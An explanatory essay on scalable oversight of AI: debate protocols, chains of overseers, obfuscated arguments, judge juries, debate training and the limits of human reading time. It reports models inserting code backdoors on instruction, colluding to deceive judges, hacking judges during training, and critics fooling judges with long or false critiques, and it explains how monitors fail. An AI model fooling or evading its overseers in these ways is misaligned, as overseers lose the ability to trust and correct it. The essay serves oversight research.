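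Debate has this property because stronger debaters also face stronger opponents. But this depends on the debaters opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might work together to deceive the judge. In Wargames, the overseen models' ratings were also mostly flat, but the overseers started so far behind that they still usually lost.

In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced a working backdoor more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection, so the steep slope is less alarming than it looks. The study's other results also call for caution. The researchers told the models to misbehave instead of training them to, and Chatbot Arena is an imperfect guide to ability because it partly measures what people like.

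### When a chain of overseers helps

A weak overseer could oversee a much stronger model through a chain of intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the strongest. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose the strongest model is 400 points more able than the first overseer, both ratings rise at the same rate, and the protocol gives an overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent. If oversight happens in a single step, the gap reduces that advantage to 200 points, and the Elo formula gives the overseer a 76% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in each, so each step succeeds 91% of the time and both succeed 83% of the time.

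Without the 600-point advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two smaller steps succeed 24% of the time each, but only 6% of the time together. These are the results for chains of different lengths:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 33% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |

If the protocol favours neither side, the overseer has at most a 50% chance of success on even the smallest possible step, so extra steps only add chances to fail. For a gap of 400 points, a second step is worthwhile only if the overseer's advantage exceeds about 175 points. Engels and colleagues prove that, with equal slopes, a single step is best when the protocol favours neither side, and their calculations suggest the same when it favours the overseen model.

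The success rates in the table of games already assume the best number of steps, so longer chains wouldn't improve them. Even an 83% success rate is low for a process a company must repeat. If every new generation of models needed a chain like that, at least one of the first four chains would probably fail. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. In practice, an untrustworthy model that passed one step would become the overseer in the next, and might approve another untrustworthy model.

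### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate fails when the honest side can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain how a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones. Suppose the debater supports a false conclusion with 100 steps. One step is wrong, but each looks 99% likely to be right. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If it attacks one at random, it will probably pick a correct step and lose. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and Barnes (2020) reported that it came up in debate experiments.

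A more expert judge wouldn't necessarily help, because even the debaters can't find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the protocol so that the opponent no longer has to:

1. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other model, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
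4. The models debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach something a person can judge.

In the example, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to find a clearly wrong estimate, and it can't do that reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can make such estimates without much more computing power than the prover.

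The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If all 100 steps were true but each looked only 99% certain, the estimator could object in the same way. The prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. Lowering each step from 99% to 98% would cut the chance that all 100 are right from 37% to 13%, so that argument isn't stable. An argument that needs only three of five independent pieces of evidence, each 90% likely to be right, has a 99.1% chance of holding. Lowering each piece to 89% reduces that chance only to 98.9%.

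For an AI that writes software, a stable argument might consist of many overlapping tests, so that no single test has to be decisive. But the prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims. The protocol rejects those claims, which makes it safer but less useful.

The proof itself needed expert oversight. The first version's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

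### Training a model against its judge

Even if a judge's weaknesses stay the same, training can make them matter more, because developers often reward a model for answers that the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, the model learns to produce it more often. This is called *judge hacking*, a form of reward hacking.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own judgments of its answers as the reward. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was so low because Zhou deliberately stopped the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason at length, it made fewer mistakes and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller.

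Zhou then tried a jury of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before the training. Shared errors explain only part of this rate. By Zhou's figures, each model accepted so many wrong answers alone that the jury would have accepted about 47% even if the models' errors had been independent.

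The first step of the clerk's protocol, requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the model's, worked much better. It cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, while merely asking the judge to recompute the answer had left it at 71.9%. In the heart-sound trial, answering first didn't help physicians, but they had no rule for what to do when their answer differed from the AI's.

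This protocol still depends on the judge's ability. Zhou proves that a judge who answers independently and accepts only matching answers can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself. The limit was about 7% in this experiment because the judge could solve most of the problems. A judge who could solve only 60% might accept up to 40% of wrong answers and would reject about 40% of right ones. The protection is therefore weakest when the model is much better than its judge.

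In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the judge's own skill or its lead over the model matters more. Wang trained two small models against judges of various sizes, in 12 combinations. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were less badly fooled by the end (correlation −0.69). In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the lead were decisive. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

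Even the best judge in the main experiments, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers. In one it accepted, the model had added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, but every other step was right.

### Do larger juries help?

Zhou's jury did badly against answers that training had made more convincing, but juries can help with ordinary ones. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested juries of openly available models on judging reasoning. The best single members scored 65.4 and 69.4 on a measure that balances both kinds of error, while their juries scored 80.8 and 80.2.

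Adding more judges to a panel has a limited effect, however. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 models had only about as much independent information as two judges, measured by whether they made the same mistakes. If 31 judges were each 70% accurate and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 99% of the time. Real panels are far less accurate because their members tend to be wrong on the same questions.

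Choosing panel members that differ from each other helps more than adding similar ones. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced up to two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. This made the panels much more diverse and raised their accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. In these panels, a less expert overseer was more useful than a more expert one that added nothing new.

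It may also become harder to find models that differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. A jury that is diverse at the start can still share weaknesses that nobody has noticed, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that repeatedly training a model against the same jury can expose them. It is therefore better to test whether a jury catches answers from a model trained to fool it.

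### Using debate during training

Unlike an ordinary jury, a critic can adapt as the model learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In debate training, the model also learned to act as a critic, earning a reward in that role if the judge rejected the solution. The judge didn't learn in either case, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

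| Training | Highest accuracy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as the model learned to fool the judge |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy held up through many more training steps |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline could be more valuable. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

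The researchers also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The model learned to fool this judge faster than the stronger one. Letting the solver reply to the critic nearly made up for the weaker judge, bringing accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, just as rebuttals made no measurable difference in the labelling experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

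But debate gives a model a second way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, though some errors may need more explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the debaters. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to fool the judge with false criticisms, and suspect that the problems were too easy for the models.

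Other sensible-sounding changes failed. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking than showing it one, and making the model number its steps lowered accuracy. Using a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

A further test used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. The judge can therefore limit the whole system, because a model may know the right answer and still be unable to get a weaker judge to accept it. All these experiments used mathematics, where there is a clear right answer. Persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to resist in subjects without one.

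### More output than anyone can read

Even a judge that no model can fool has to find time to judge. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read everything their agents produced in a week:

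| Department | Reading time | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so the last row represents more than six million words, which is more than one person could read in the 168 hours of a week. Much of the output is probably routine, and nobody needs to read all of it, but checking a program takes much longer than reading it. Anthropic uses AI more heavily than most organisations, so these figures may show where others are heading more than where they are now.

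According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a human. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. A protocol that adds steps for the overseer, as most in earlier experiments do, would make agents wait even longer.

One response is to check a random sample. An engineer reading for 40 hours could cover about 9% of the output. If they recognised every fault they read, they would have a 9% chance of finding a fault that occurred once, 63% for one that occurred ten times, and 95% for one that occurred 30 times. Sampling is therefore a good way to find repeated faults, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous action.

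Another option is to have AI systems read the output first. To cut an engineer's reading to ten hours a week, they would have to filter out almost 98% of the output. The engineer could then catch only the errors that the filter passed on, so most of the oversight would depend on the filter. If the filter came from the same company as the agents, it might also make the same mistakes.

How an organisation divides the work also affects how well AI overseers perform. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) found that AI judges became less accurate when they had to make many decisions at once, even when the computing budget per decision stayed the same. Splitting the decisions into smaller batches improved accuracy without increasing the total budget, and made the judges harder to exploit.

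*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight an organisation needs and the oversight it achieves. Automating AI research could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments to review, or narrow it by freeing researchers' time and providing better monitoring tools. But a company may spend the saved time building more powerful models instead. The paper therefore recommends that companies measure how researchers spend their time and how many errors get past review.

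Automation may also reduce the supply of experts. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer do the work themselves could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. At Anthropic, junior employees' share of technical staff fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%. Hochstein worries that an industry without junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy relative to technical expertise. This suggests that managers increasingly value process skill, but it doesn't show that people hired this way are better overseers.

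### What a better protocol can't change

Sampling can do much more when one wrong judgment can't change the result. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) study large tasks that combine many separate judgments, such as working out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. Earlier mathematical results show that no protocol can efficiently check every task of this kind without a truthful debater. Guan and colleagues show that efficient checking without one is possible if the task is *robust*, meaning that changing a small share of the judgments would leave the answer unchanged.

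In this protocol, the model commits to its answer and all the judgments behind it, and the overseer checks a random sample of those judgments. Between questions, the overseer restores the model to an earlier saved state, so the model can't remember previous questions and adjust its story to fit them, unless it can store information elsewhere.

If changing any 1% of the judgments could never alter the answer, a model defending a wrong answer must lie about more than 1% of them. An overseer who checks 300 judgments at random would then miss all the lies less than 5% of the time, whether the task involves 10,000 judgments or ten million. In an experiment that used an image classifier as the source of judgments, the overseer needed a median of about 76 checks, even for a task with 67 million judgments.

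But a legal case can depend on a single email. If one judgment out of 10,000 decides the answer, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of including it. Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness, because it rejects arguments that depend on many delicate steps. Neither protocol can remove this difficulty, because it comes from the task.

The other limits also have a part that better design can change and a part that it can't:

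| Limit | What a better protocol can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors left to correct | How many people must agree to overrule the AI | Errors that all the overseers share |
| A large capability gap | The overseer's advantage, and how much the model gains from being stronger | The odds, if every available protocol favours the model |
| Obfuscated arguments | Which side has to find the flaw | The lack of a stable argument for some true claims |
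| Judge hacking | Whether the judge answers first, and what critics may do | What the judge can't recognise even with help |
| Limited attention | Which output people read | The number of hours they have |

Greater expertise can help with some of the problems in the last column. A more skilled judge recognises more right answers, and a specialist may know which email to open first. But expertise does little about errors that specialists share, and one engineer, however skilled, can't do 424 hours of reading in a week.

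An overseer who reaches one of these limits can still refuse to accept the answer, as the clerk does when the AI disagrees. But as models improve, a larger share of the answers held this way are correct. Suppose a clerk is 70% accurate, makes errors independently of the AI, and holds every yes-or-no answer on which the two disagree. If the AI is 80% accurate, 63% of the answers the clerk holds are right. That share rises to 89% with a 95% accurate AI and 98% with a 99% accurate AI.
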